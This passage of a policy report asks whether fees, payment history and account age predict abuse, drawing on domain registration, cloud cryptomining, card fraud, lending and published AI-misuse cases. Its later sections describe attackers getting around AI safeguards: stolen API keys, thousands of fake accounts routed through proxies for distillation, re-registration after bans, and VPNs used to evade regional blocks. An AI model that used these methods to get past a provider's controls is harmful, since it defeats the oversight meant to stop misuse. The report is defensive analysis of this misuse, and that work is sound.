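Honest customers pay a flat price as well as abusers. In *Domain Registration Policy Strategies and the Fight against Online Crime*, Szurdi and Christin proposed a price per domain name that rises with the number of names a customer owns. Most honest registrants need only one or two names, while spammers and operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) need a constant supply of new ones to evade blocklists.

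In their model, n names spread evenly over i identities cost

i × α × (n/i)^β

where α is the price of a single name and β sets how steeply the price climbs. With α at $10 and β at 1, ten names cost $100. With β at 2, ten names under one identity cost $1,000. A criminal could get back to $100 by using ten identities, so the proposal also needs identity checks. Suppose each check costs the buyer $4 and each fake identity costs $100, which is roughly what some sets of stolen documents sold for on black markets. The criminal's cheapest option is then to split the ten names over three identities, for about $650 in total. An honest buyer of one name pays $14.

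Szurdi and Christin simulated how criminals would respond, using estimates of what different kinds of crime earn. They set β to 3, which made the price climb even more steeply, and compared fake identities that cost $100 with free ones. Typosquatters, who profit from people mistyping popular addresses, registered 82% fewer names but kept 84% of their profits. Botnet operators registered 90% fewer names and kept 59% of their profits. Most of the names that criminals gave up earned them little, and the most successful criminals carried on even under the harshest settings.

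These results come from a model, and no registry tried the scheme. They still show that a fall in the number of bad accounts can overstate the reduction in harm. An AI provider that introduced a fee and saw 82% fewer abusive accounts might have mainly removed the least capable abusers, without removing most of the harm.

The price needed to deter abuse depends on what else the seller does. Chachra and colleagues (2014), cited by Szurdi and Christin, estimated that a domain name would have to cost at least $100 to make spamming unprofitable if blocklists were the only other defence. If someone shut the spammers' domains down completely, less than $3 would be enough. A small fee can therefore deter a lot of abuse when the seller closes bad accounts before they earn back the fee.

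### Free computing time

Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour or minute, and many offer some time free to attract customers. Thieves can make money from that time by mining cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that earn digital coins.

In *Early Detection of Fraud Storms in the Cloud*, Microsoft researchers (Neuvirth, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) describe "fraud storms" on Azure, the company's cloud platform. These storms begin when fraudsters find a weakness in the sign-up process and exploit it en masse. Azure had several kinds of account, including free trials and accounts billed at the end of the month, each with its own sign-up checks. Microsoft typically got proof only about a month after the fraud, for example when it learned that a card had been stolen. That delay was about as long as OpenAI's old 30-day wait for its top tier.

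A month was too long to wait during a storm, so the researchers looked for faster signals in hourly counts of processor cores in use and new subscriptions from January to September 2014. They first trained a system to estimate how many cores fraudsters were using, but it detected no storms, probably because usage during a storm was so unlike usage at other times. They then built a system that predicted the next hour's totals and raised an alarm if the real numbers were improbably high. It caught more storms than a leading alternative at the same rate of false alarms, but it also raised alarms about harmless events, such as a change in the platform's default region.

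The researchers expected usage patterns to remain a reliable sign of fraud, even though methods of getting past sign-up change whenever someone finds a new weakness. Customers who pay their own bills use as little computing as they can, while fraudsters use as much as possible. But an alarm based on total usage works only because a surge of fraud is large enough to show up in the figures for a whole data centre, so it would miss one careful intruder.

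Mining cryptocurrency on free accounts earns far less than the computing it uses is worth. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a campaign that the security company Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. Its operators automatically opened free accounts on GitHub, Heroku and other services for software developers, using a different network address for each account, a real web browser controlled by scripts, and software that solved the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Sysdig estimated that earning $137 would take several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's computing. It estimated GitHub's cost at $15 a month per account, which implies nearly 6,900 accounts running for a month and earning about two cents each.

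A charge of ten cents per account would have made the mining unprofitable, if the miners actually had to pay it. Of the evidence reviewed here, this case most favors entry fees, because the abuse needs thousands of accounts, each account earns almost nothing, and an honest developer would hardly notice the fee.

It is difficult to make the miners pay. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later traced more than 130,000 accounts to the same operation, which was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports that some of the accounts on other platforms had unpaid bills, one of the largest being $190. Unit 42 concluded that the miners had probably given fake or stolen card details, used the service until it cut them off, and then left. For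 these accounts, a card on file was not evidence that the holder was willing to pay, let alone that they had good intentions.

GitLab, a rival of GitHub, tried a card requirement during a similar wave of cryptocurrency mining. From 17 May 2021, new free users had to enter a valid credit or debit card before they could run jobs on its shared machines. GitLab (2021) said it would check the card with a one-dollar authorisation but take no money. It called the solution imperfect and said that more barriers would make abuse "more difficult and expensive". GitLab exempted paying customers and, based on account age alone, free users who had joined before that date.

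GitLab's card requirement helped for a few months. By September, staff reported that mining was rising again because some dedicated miners were using one card to validate many accounts. GitLab's *Add "Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse"* proposed storing each card's type, last four digits and time of validation, so that GitLab could find all the accounts validated with a bad card and block them together. It gave no figure for how much the original rule had reduced mining. GitLab had also introduced usage quotas and other controls around the same time, so even a precise figure would not isolate the card requirement's effect.

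GitLab's experience closely matches Douceur's warning about tests of resources that an attacker can reuse. A card authorisation costs nothing, so an attacker can use the same card for the hundredth account as easily as for the first, but they could not reuse a dollar that GitLab had actually charged. GitLab moved some way towards relying on actual payment in January 2022, when it dropped the card requirement for jobs in any workspace whose owner had unused computing minutes that they had bought. By April 2024, according to GitLab's *Instance Resiliency*, the company was combining identity verification, limits on computing time and rules that checked for suspicious code before a job ran.

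Attackers can also avoid the charge by getting access through a route that is free. Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, reported that cryptocurrency miners had reached Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, through free courses on the education site Coursera that included access to it. A provider that checks cards carefully at sign-up may still be exposed to abuse through partners, student programmes and promotional credits.

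A hijacked account has already passed whatever test its owner faced. In April 2022 GitLab added checks at login to stop credential stuffing, in which criminals try many stolen passwords. GitLab (2022) reported that this reduced spam and mining as well as the risk of account takeover. Some of the miners may have been using other people's accounts, although the checks would also hinder bots logging in to accounts they had opened themselves. A waiting period can slow down someone who opens new accounts, but it also makes old accounts more valuable to steal.

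### Paying for a badge

Some services withhold features from users until they pay. Since 2015, Valve has required users of Steam, its online game store, to spend at least $5 before they can do things such as send friend requests or sell items on the community market. Valve reasoned that scammers and spammers usually spend nothing on the accounts they use.

Steam's $5 minimum costs an ordinary player nothing extra, because the money buys games. A spammer who uses a thousand accounts has to spend $5,000, and risks losing an account's purchases if Valve bans it. The minimum is a sensible defence for the same reason that a ten-cent fee would have made PURPLEURCHIN's mining unprofitable. It also has the same weakness, because a scammer who expects to steal $500 of game items from one victim can easily afford $5.

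Twitter, now called X, used to give a blue checkmark to well-known people and organisations after confirming who they were, so the public read it as proof of identity. In November 2022 it began selling the mark for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised for the confusion, and Twitter temporarily stopped selling the marks.

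In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because of its paid checkmark. It found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which made it harder for users to judge whether accounts were authentic. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them from falsely claiming to have done so.

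Twitter's checkmark was informative because people couldn't buy it. Once they could, it mostly showed that the account holder was willing to pay $8, and impersonators had more reason than most users to do so. Similarly, if an AI provider's billing department labels paying customers "trusted", other staff may later mistake that label for evidence of trustworthiness when deciding who may use a model for biological research.

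### When one account is enough

The fake Eli Lilly account is also a rare example of an attacker who needed only one account, and the charge didn't stop them. Some phishing domains are similar examples. Nearly half of those that Nosyk and colleagues examined cost $2 or less, but usps.bar sold for $69 and dhlcenter.net for $56. The researchers suspect that price matters less to criminals with plenty of stolen cards or cryptocurrency. Criminals may also be willing to pay more for a name that convincingly imitates a delivery company.

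Szurdi and Christin conclude that registration policies are ineffective against phishing aimed at particular people, because it needs only a couple of carefully chosen domain names. Under their steep prices for bulk buyers, such an attacker would pay about as much as a small business that wants a website, plus the cost of one fake identity.

Taking phishing domains down quickly doesn't seem to reduce abuse much either. Nosyk and colleagues found very little relationship between how long a registrar left phishing domains online and how many it attracted. They think even a short time online can yield enough stolen passwords to make a phishing domain worthwhile.

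Restrictions on who can register are more promising, because showing a document is a risk even for someone who does it only once. But the 19% reduction in odds comes from phishing domains in general, and phishers often buy in bulk, so it may reflect the nuisance of passing the same check many times.

Charges may still deter people who need only one account. Data on abuse usually count domains, accounts or hours of computing, so high-volume offenders account for almost all of the totals. If a higher price had deterred every phisher who wanted just one domain name, the total of 14,474 might hardly have changed, and a regression on that total would not have detected the effect.

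## What does payment history predict in card payments and lending?

The phishing study could show which registrars attracted criminals, but it couldn't identify the criminals among their customers. Banks and card companies have to judge each customer individually, often within seconds of an attempted purchase, and they look at account age and past purchases to do so. They mostly want to know whether the person paying is the cardholder.

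### What an online shop tells the bank

An online shop can't see the card or the person holding it. EMV 3-D Secure is a standard that lets the shop get help from the bank that issued the card. EMVCo (2022), the industry body that maintains the standard, says its purpose is to confirm that the buyer "is the actual cardholder".

The shop sends the issuer data about the purchase, the payment method and the customer's device, and the issuer immediately estimates the risk. EMVCo lists the cardholder's transaction history among the inputs to this estimate. If the risk looks low, the issuer accepts the purchase without asking the customer anything, which the industry calls the frictionless flow. If the risk looks high, the issuer asks the customer for more information, such as a one-time code, which EMVCo's *Optimising Online Payment Authentication with EMV 3-D Secure* calls the challenge flow.

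The shop can also describe the customer's account with the shop itself:

| Field | What the shop can report |
|---|---|
| Age of the customer's account | No account; opened during this purchase; under 30 days; 30–60 days; over 60 days |
| Time the card has been on the account | The same five options |
| Last change of address, card or users | During this purchase; under 30 days ago; 30–60 days; over 60 days |
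| Last password change | None; during this purchase; under 30 days ago; 30–60 days; over 60 days |
| First use of the delivery address | This purchase; under 30 days ago; 30–60 days; over 60 days |
| Purchases in the past six months | A number |
| Transactions in the past day and year, including abandoned ones | Two numbers |
| Attempts to add a card in the past day | A number |
| Account name and delivery name | Identical or different |
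| Suspicious activity on the account, including past fraud | Seen or not seen |

The shop can add how and when it last confirmed the cardholder's identity in an earlier purchase, according to *3D Secure 2.0 data elements*, a developer guide.

The oldest account-age bracket begins at just over 60 days. A shop can also send the exact date the account opened, so an issuer may still treat a ten-year-old account differently from a three-month-old one. But the brackets suggest that the designers cared most about telling new accounts from established ones and expected most of the benefit of waiting to come in the first two months.

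Several of the fields are there to keep the bank from trusting an account just because it is old. A six-year-old account with a new password, card and delivery address looks a lot like an account takeover, and its age is no reassurance if a thief is now using it. Many attempts to add a card in one day suggest that someone is trying a list of stolen numbers. An AI provider that looks only at total payments and the date of the first one would miss these recent changes.

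None of these fields records what the customer will do with the goods. If someone orders a kitchen knife from a shop they have used for six years, on their usual laptop and to their usual address, the order will probably go through without extra checks, whatever the knife is for.

The standard also gives no fraud rates for these fields. Each issuer decides how much weight to give a 20-day-old account, so including account age in the standard shows that the industry considers it useful, but not how useful it is. Any figure an issuer calculated would be for stolen cards and accounts, not for severe misuse of AI.

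### Using old purchases to answer a fraud claim

Purchase history matters again if the cardholder later tells the bank that someone else made the purchase. The bank can then open a dispute and take the money back from the shop. Some of these claims are false. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) defines first-party misuse as cardholders reporting fraud on transactions they authorised.

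Visa's answer is a rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0, which took effect in April 2023 and lets a shop rebut the claim with the customer's own earlier purchases. Visa loosened one part of the rule and tightened another on 24 October 2026. The current conditions, as set out in Chargeflow's *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0 Explained* (2022), which the dispute-software company updated in November 2026, are:

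1. There are two earlier purchases on the same card, or on a linked credential such as a token, that the issuer has not reported as fraud.
2. Both are more than 120 and no more than 365 days older than the dispute.
3. At least two of four details match across all three purchases: the login, the delivery address, the device and the internet (IP) address. One of the two must be the device or the IP address.

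Suppose a developer buys API credits in May, June and October 2026, then tells the bank that someone else made the October purchase. The bank processes the dispute on 1 December. The May and June purchases are old enough to count as evidence, but a September purchase would not be. If all three purchases came from the same login and IP address, the provider can use the first two to answer the claim, and the loss can move from the provider to the bank.

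A matching login and delivery address would not be enough, presumably because anyone who steals a password also gets the login and often a saved address, while the owner's device or internet connection is harder to copy. Until October, a shop could also try to count a device's ID and its "fingerprint" (an identifier derived from its hardware and software settings) as two separate matches. They now count as one. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4* also describes this change.

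The other October change lets earlier purchases from other merchants count too. Under the 2023 rule, according to Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023), they had to be from the same merchant, so a first-time buyer could never qualify. Once a dispute is under way, though, the shop's payment bank can submit only transactions that it processed itself. Before a dispute, Visa itself selects between two and five earlier transactions and asks the shop for the matching details, according to *Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) in the Pre-dispute and Pre-arbitration Environments* from Verifi, which Visa owns.

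This kind of history can reasonably carry over from one shop to another, because every shop is checking whether the same person is paying. Google's tiers similarly count money spent on file storage. That is reasonable for judging whether a customer's payments are good, but storing files has nothing to do with how someone will use a model.

The 120-day minimum gives cardholders time to report fraud. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2022) explains that purchases this old are past the time limit for a fraud dispute, so nobody can later report them as fraudulent too. RapidCents gives the limit as 120 days from the date Visa processed the transaction.

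AI providers' waiting periods are much shorter. A customer can reach Google's Tier 3 after $1,000 in payments and 30 days. The cardholder's bank could still dispute all of those payments as fraud then, and would have another three months to dispute even the first. Under Visa's rule, that customer has no usable history yet. Waiting a month probably does catch a good share of stolen cards, since Microsoft typically got its proof of fraud on Azure after about that long. But a provider that treats 30 days of payments as settled is more trusting than the card network, even about whether the payments are genuine.

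Visa's guidance doesn't give an error rate for the rule. According to RapidCents, Visa reports that Order Insight, the Verifi service that shares purchase details with banks, has helped shops deflect about 40% to 45% of confirmed first-party misuse disputes. That figure doesn't measure how many real victims have a claim rejected because, for example, a relative used the family computer. Two purchases and 120 days are best understood as terms for settling disputes about money, where both sides can accept occasional errors.

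The evidence also comes from the merchant, who benefits if the claim fails. Visa says it runs algorithms to look for anomalies in what merchants submit. Chargeflow reports that a merchant caught falsifying data loses one of the two ways of using the rule until someone confirms in writing that the problem is fixed.

### When the real customer is the cheat

Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule, a good purchase history counts against a customer who claims a purchase was fraudulent. The more closely the disputed purchase matches earlier ones, the more likely it is that the customer made it and is mistaken or lying. Visa needed the rule because people with real names, real cards and clean records sometimes make false fraud claims.

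How often they do so is unclear. Chargeflow cites research by Ethoca, a Mastercard company, that puts first-party fraud at 75% of all fraud at online businesses. RapidCents cites a Visa survey in which merchants identified 18% of fraudulent disputes as "friendly fraud", another name for first-party fraud. The figures measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Companies that sell dispute services also have a reason to prefer the higher figure.

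This is difficult partly because nobody can see what the customer was thinking. In another survey that RapidCents cites, 35% of cardholders said they had mistaken a legitimate purchase for fraud, often because they didn't recognise the name on the statement. Confused and dishonest customers both leave a record of an ordinary purchase from their usual device, followed by a claim that they didn't make it. If the card industry can't reliably tell them apart using the purchase, the claim and years of history, an AI provider shouldn't expect to infer intent from the payments alone.

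First-party fraud is also a direct problem for AI providers, since a customer can use up their credits and then dispute the charge. Tenure does help here, by giving the provider a record that connects the customer to the purchase rather than by predicting honesty. That record improves the provider's chance of keeping the money.

### Good records that someone built to abuse

Lenders depend on payment history more than shops do. A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind, using information such as past repayments, current debts and the age of the borrower's accounts. Payment history is a decent guide here because it records the same behaviour the lender is trying to predict, and because most people who default do so after losing a job, getting ill or borrowing too much, not because they are trying to cheat anyone.

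Bust-out fraud is the exception. The borrower intends to default from the start, but pays on time for months or years so that lenders will raise the credit limit, then spends it all at once and disappears. Suppose someone opens five cards with limits of $1,000 each, uses them for ordinary shopping and pays every bill in full. After two years the limits are $10,000 each, so the fraudster can take $50,000 instead of $5,000. If the shopping was for things they needed anyway, the good record cost them almost nothing. Some fraudsters also pay off the cards with cheques that will bounce, so that they can spend the limit a second time before the bank finds out.

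Reputation theory predicts this strategy when people can profit by exploiting a good record. It defeats a credit score because a patient fraudster looks like one of the lender's best customers until the last few days. Lenders can look for late changes, such as a sudden jump in borrowing across several cards, but people who have just lost their income may behave similarly. Even afterwards, a lender often can't prove whether the borrower committed fraud.

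A lending record is still better evidence of honesty than an AI account's payment record. In any month, a borrower with a $5,000 limit could borrow the full amount and never repay it, so each month of repayment is a chance to steal that the borrower didn't take. A repayment record rules out people who would have stolen $5,000 at the first chance, though not someone waiting to steal $50,000. A customer who prepays for API credits has no similar chance to steal, except by dishonestly disputing the charges.

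The lender can also raise the limit in steps and check repayment at each one. An AI provider could similarly give access to less dangerous capabilities first, but someone who only wants help with a pathogen has no reason to misuse those.

In synthetic identity fraud, the fraudster invents a borrower by combining real and false details, such as a child's Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth, and applies for credit. The first lender will probably refuse, but in the United States the application itself can be enough for a credit bureau to open a file on the invented borrower. The fraudster can then pay to have that borrower added as an authorised user on a stranger's credit card with a good payment history. The card's history often appears in the new file, so an identity created three months ago can seem to have ten years of reliable borrowing. The fraudster can then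 build up credit limits and bust out as before.

Waiting periods are much less effective against invented identities than against stolen cards, because there is no real cardholder to spot the charges. The fraudster receives the statements, and a child whose identity number is being used may not find out until they apply for a loan as an adult. A bust-out under the borrower's own name also has no outside victim to notice it early.

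Invented identities also weaken any check that relies on credit files. A provider with only a short payment record for a customer could ask a credit bureau whether the customer has a long history elsewhere. This would catch careless fakes, but it would favour invented identities whose creators had built up a long credit history for them.

### Do people who pay their bills behave better at work?

A payment record might still reflect a person's general character. If people who pay reliably are also less likely to lie, steal or break rules, a provider could treat a good payment record as weak evidence of good intent even where no money is at risk. Many American employers have relied on a similar assumption when checking applicants' credit before hiring them.

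*An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) examined how credit scores relate to personality and job performance. About 200 people filled in a personality survey and the researchers obtained their credit scores, according to an article on the website of the New Economy Project, a New York advocacy group. TIME reported that immediate supervisors also completed surveys about the participants' performance at work.

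In one study, people with higher credit scores did their jobs better and were more inclined to help out beyond their formal duties. HR Tests (2012), a blog about hiring methods, attributes this to conscientiousness, which was also associated with higher scores. But credit scores had no significant relationship with workplace deviance, which includes theft. People with higher scores also tended to be less agreeable, possibly because agreeable people take out another store card when the clerk suggests it.

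The conscientiousness result is almost as discouraging for an AI provider as the lack of a link with theft. It suggests that a good financial record picks out people who are organised and finish what they start, qualities that are as useful to someone planning an attack as they are to an employee.

The study was too small to rule out a weak link with deviance. With 200 people, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study would miss a true correlation of that size about half the time. Such a correlation would explain only 2% of the variation in behaviour and be of little use for judging individuals. A bigger problem is that supervisors can report only what they notice. An employee who steals without being caught may get an excellent review, much as an AI customer whose misuse goes undetected keeps a clean account.

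Other research has produced mixed results. Oppler and colleagues reported in 2008 that employees with past financial problems were more likely to engage in counterproductive behaviour at work, which overlaps heavily with what Bernerth and colleagues called deviance. Bryan and Palmer (2012) compared credit histories with performance ratings and dismissal decisions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*, they saw "no benefit" in using credit history to predict performance or turnover. This conflicts with the better job performance that Bernerth and colleagues found, so even their favourable result is uncertain.

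Oppler's finding and Bernerth's could both be right. Serious debt may push a few people towards theft even if there is no steady relationship between credit scores and honesty across the whole range of scores. In that case, a bad record would be mildly informative and a good one barely informative.

A made-up example shows how little a credit check can reveal about who will steal. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 employees have had serious money problems, and 2% of them steal from their employer, double the 1% rate among everyone else. There would then be 20 thieves with money problems and 90 without, so 82% of the thieves would pass a credit check, as would 90% of the honest employees. The likelihood ratio for passing is therefore only 1.1, even lower than the 1.2 for restrictions on who can register a domain name.

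There are also reasons to expect a weaker link in AI misuse than at work. Debt gives an employee a motive to steal, and it might give someone a motive to use a model for scams or extortion. But it gives nobody a reason to build a biological weapon, and state-backed hacking groups have a government to pay their bills. The workers in these studies also had no reason to game their credit scores, whereas attackers would have a reason to game a published spending rule.

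A usage tier is also a cruder measure than a credit score because it doesn't include debts, missed payments to other companies or bankruptcies. Someone deep in debt could still reach OpenAI's top tier by buying $500 of credits, while someone with perfect credit and a small project would stay in the lowest tier.

Using fuller financial records would create its own false refusals. Bryan and Palmer argued that a credit history probably reflects not only responsibility but also inaccuracies and many things outside a person's control. The Association for Psychological Science also cites work by Volpone and colleagues (2015), who warn in their title of "adverse impact", which occurs when a hiring test rejects some groups much more often than others. A provider that used credit records to decide who could work with a biology model would turn away some researchers because of a medical bill or a clerical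 error, and others because they had just moved to the country and had no credit file yet.

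## What do known cases of AI misuse show about the accounts involved?

The most direct evidence comes from reports that AI companies publish on some of the customers they ban, since domain names, card payments and loans are only analogies for AI accounts. These reports describe in detail what the attackers did but contain much less about their accounts.

The fullest report on AI misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. The table shows what companies have disclosed about the accounts in these and other cases. Microsoft investigated Storm-2139,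 OpenAI investigated the Cambodian scams and the Chinese influence campaigns, and Anthropic investigated the rest.

| Case | Free or paid | Age of accounts | Whose accounts | How the company found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Espionage by a suspected Chinese state group, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Its own monitoring |
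| Storm-2139, 2024–25 | Paid for by victims | Not disclosed | Stolen from customers and resold | Misuse of customers' keys |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters | Partly paid for by victims | Not disclosed | Partly stolen from customers | Not disclosed |
| Hacking of European political parties and media | Paid for by victims | Not disclosed | Stolen from customers | Not disclosed |
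| Malware aimed at people in Iran | Free | Not disclosed | Attacker's own | Not disclosed |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali | Subscription | Not disclosed | Attacker's own | Not disclosed |
| Software for an attack-drone swarm, Russia | Not disclosed | Months | Attackers' own | Internal investigation |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Attacker's own | Internal investigation |
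| Grant application for research on orthopoxviruses | Not disclosed | New | A reseller's | Not disclosed |
| Platform serving researchers who work on the chikungunya virus | Subscriptions, after a first ban | New, after a first ban | Resellers' and fake accounts | A safety classifier blocked a request |
| Distillation by three Chinese AI labs | At least partly paid | Not disclosed | Fake accounts, often through proxies | Traffic patterns and account data |
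| Distillation by Alibaba | At least partly paid | Not disclosed | Fake accounts | Not disclosed |
| Scams from Cambodia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Apparently the scammers' own | A tip from WhatsApp |
| Chinese influence campaigns about US technology | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Apparently the operators' own | Not disclosed |

Twelve of the fifteen cases give no account age, and none gives the account's spending or usage tier. Anthropic's two best-known cases of 2025 are among the least informative. In August, it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November, it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same tool to spy on companies and governments. Neither case helps to show whether a spend threshold or a waiting period would have stopped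 anyone.

### Attackers with good accounts

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold access to AI models on Azure. Microsoft sued its members in December 2024, alleging that they had used customers' stolen credentials and got around the safety controls. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The complaint described systematic theft of API keys from several customers, although Microsoft didn't know exactly how the group had obtained them all.

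Anthropic found similar thefts in 2026. A hacker who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys and broke into at least 14 organisations. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic says these keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

In the cases involving stolen keys, the payment history was genuine but belonged to the victim. A stolen key works at whatever tier its owner has reached, so a provider that checked payment history or account age would have been assessing the victim rather than the hacker.

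The Russian drone developers opened their own accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons project in mid-May 2026, so they would probably have passed a 30-day waiting period. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found only ordinary freelance work on eight of them. In the reputation models described earlier, a malicious customer imitates an honest one, but these developers may not have been pretending, since they had civilian clients as well as a military project.

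Some of the influence operations also came from working businesses. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency, and a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics to a technology company in Istanbul. Anthropic doesn't say what either firm paid, but a company with real clients and regular invoices is the kind of customer that would qualify for a higher usage tier.

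Other cases give more support to waiting periods. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A one-month waiting period would have delayed that account's access by at least that long. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, Russian-speaking malware developers used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions in 2025. A waiting period would have disrupted these sessions too.

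Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. A waiting period for new accounts could have delayed that return, but it would not have affected the platform's users, who continued to reach Claude through partner companies.

When attackers failed to get a more dangerous capability, something other than payment history usually stopped them. One Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI company's production keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. A paying customer's key was not enough to reach that model, and every attempt failed. Anthropic's biology classifiers limited another user, who was planning bird flu experiments, to the company's weakest models for weeks.

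### The distillation campaigns

AI companies have disclosed far more about how many accounts were used for distillation than for other misuse. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for their own models. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million.

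The labs mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over many accounts, some on Anthropic's API and others on cloud platforms that offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

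People most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programmes and startup schemes. Anthropic tightened verification for all three, but did not publish how many accounts came through each. Such schemes often give free or discounted access to people who claim a particular status, and an unchecked claim is poor evidence. Coursera courses were a similar weak point, as they gave cryptocurrency miners free access to Google's Vertex AI.

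Larger campaigns followed. In June 2026, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, it had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT. According to Anthropic, Google also published a report on distillation in 2026.

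Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each account was:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Moonshot, ten days in 2026 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 273 | 770,609 | 282 |

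The accounts were surely not equally busy, and Alibaba's traffic later peaked at more than 800 exchanges per account in a day. But an account that sends six requests a day is hard to distinguish by volume from a hobbyist's. Even OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows more requests in a minute than the average account in any of these campaigns sent in a day, so rate limits at that level would not have constrained that average account. Much tighter limits would burden a distiller by forcing it to open more accounts, but MiniMax and Alibaba evidently had access to thousands.

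### Payment details that connect accounts

Anthropic noticed that accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Payment records helped it spot the accounts as a group, which it could do even if no single account looked suspicious.

Here the provider uses payment data to look for signs that apparently separate customers are the same customer, as GitLab hoped to do with miners who reused a card. This differs from a usage tier because the amount paid is irrelevant and the provider isn't treating payment as evidence of good intent.

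Alibaba's accounts were harder to connect this way. One pool of nearly 5,000 used disposable email addresses and virtual cards. A payment company can issue many virtual card numbers that draw on the same source of money, so each account can have a different number. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Proxy services also use stolen cards, whose owners have no connection with each other.

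Free accounts have no card to compare, so investigators have to link them through other details. Anthropic linked free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator, to the Iranian malware developer but didn't say how. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Other account details can therefore provide some of the benefit of payment data, and the provider shouldn't treat different card numbers as proof of different customers.

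### What ban counts measure

Case reports cover a tiny share of the accounts that companies close. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025).

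The almost eightfold rise in six months could have happened without customers becoming more malicious. Claude may have gained users, proxy services may have opened more fake accounts, and Anthropic may have become better at finding them. The totals may also count different things. Anthropic mentions only violations of the usage policy on the 2025 pages, but also mentions the terms of service and the rules on supported regions on the 2026 pages.

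Regional bans show why a ban is poor evidence that an account was malicious. Anthropic banned researchers for being in places it doesn't serve. They had used Claude to study toxins, which Anthropic described as potentially dangerous work, but it said that it was not asserting that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, and the Russian propagandists described in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location. Presumably some Russians who just want help with their homework do the same. A count of bans for evading regional rules would put both groups in the same category.

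Some bans are also mistakes. Customers appealed 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11%, compared with about 3% in the previous six months. The 11% can't be applied to all bans, because an honest customer who has lost a paid account has much more reason to appeal than someone who has lost one of thousands of fake accounts.

None of these totals is broken down by plan, spending, account age or reason for the ban. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published rates of AI misuse by spending or account age. This is the most important gap in the public evidence, because these companies presumably have the payment dates and amounts in their billing systems.

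### The missing comparison group

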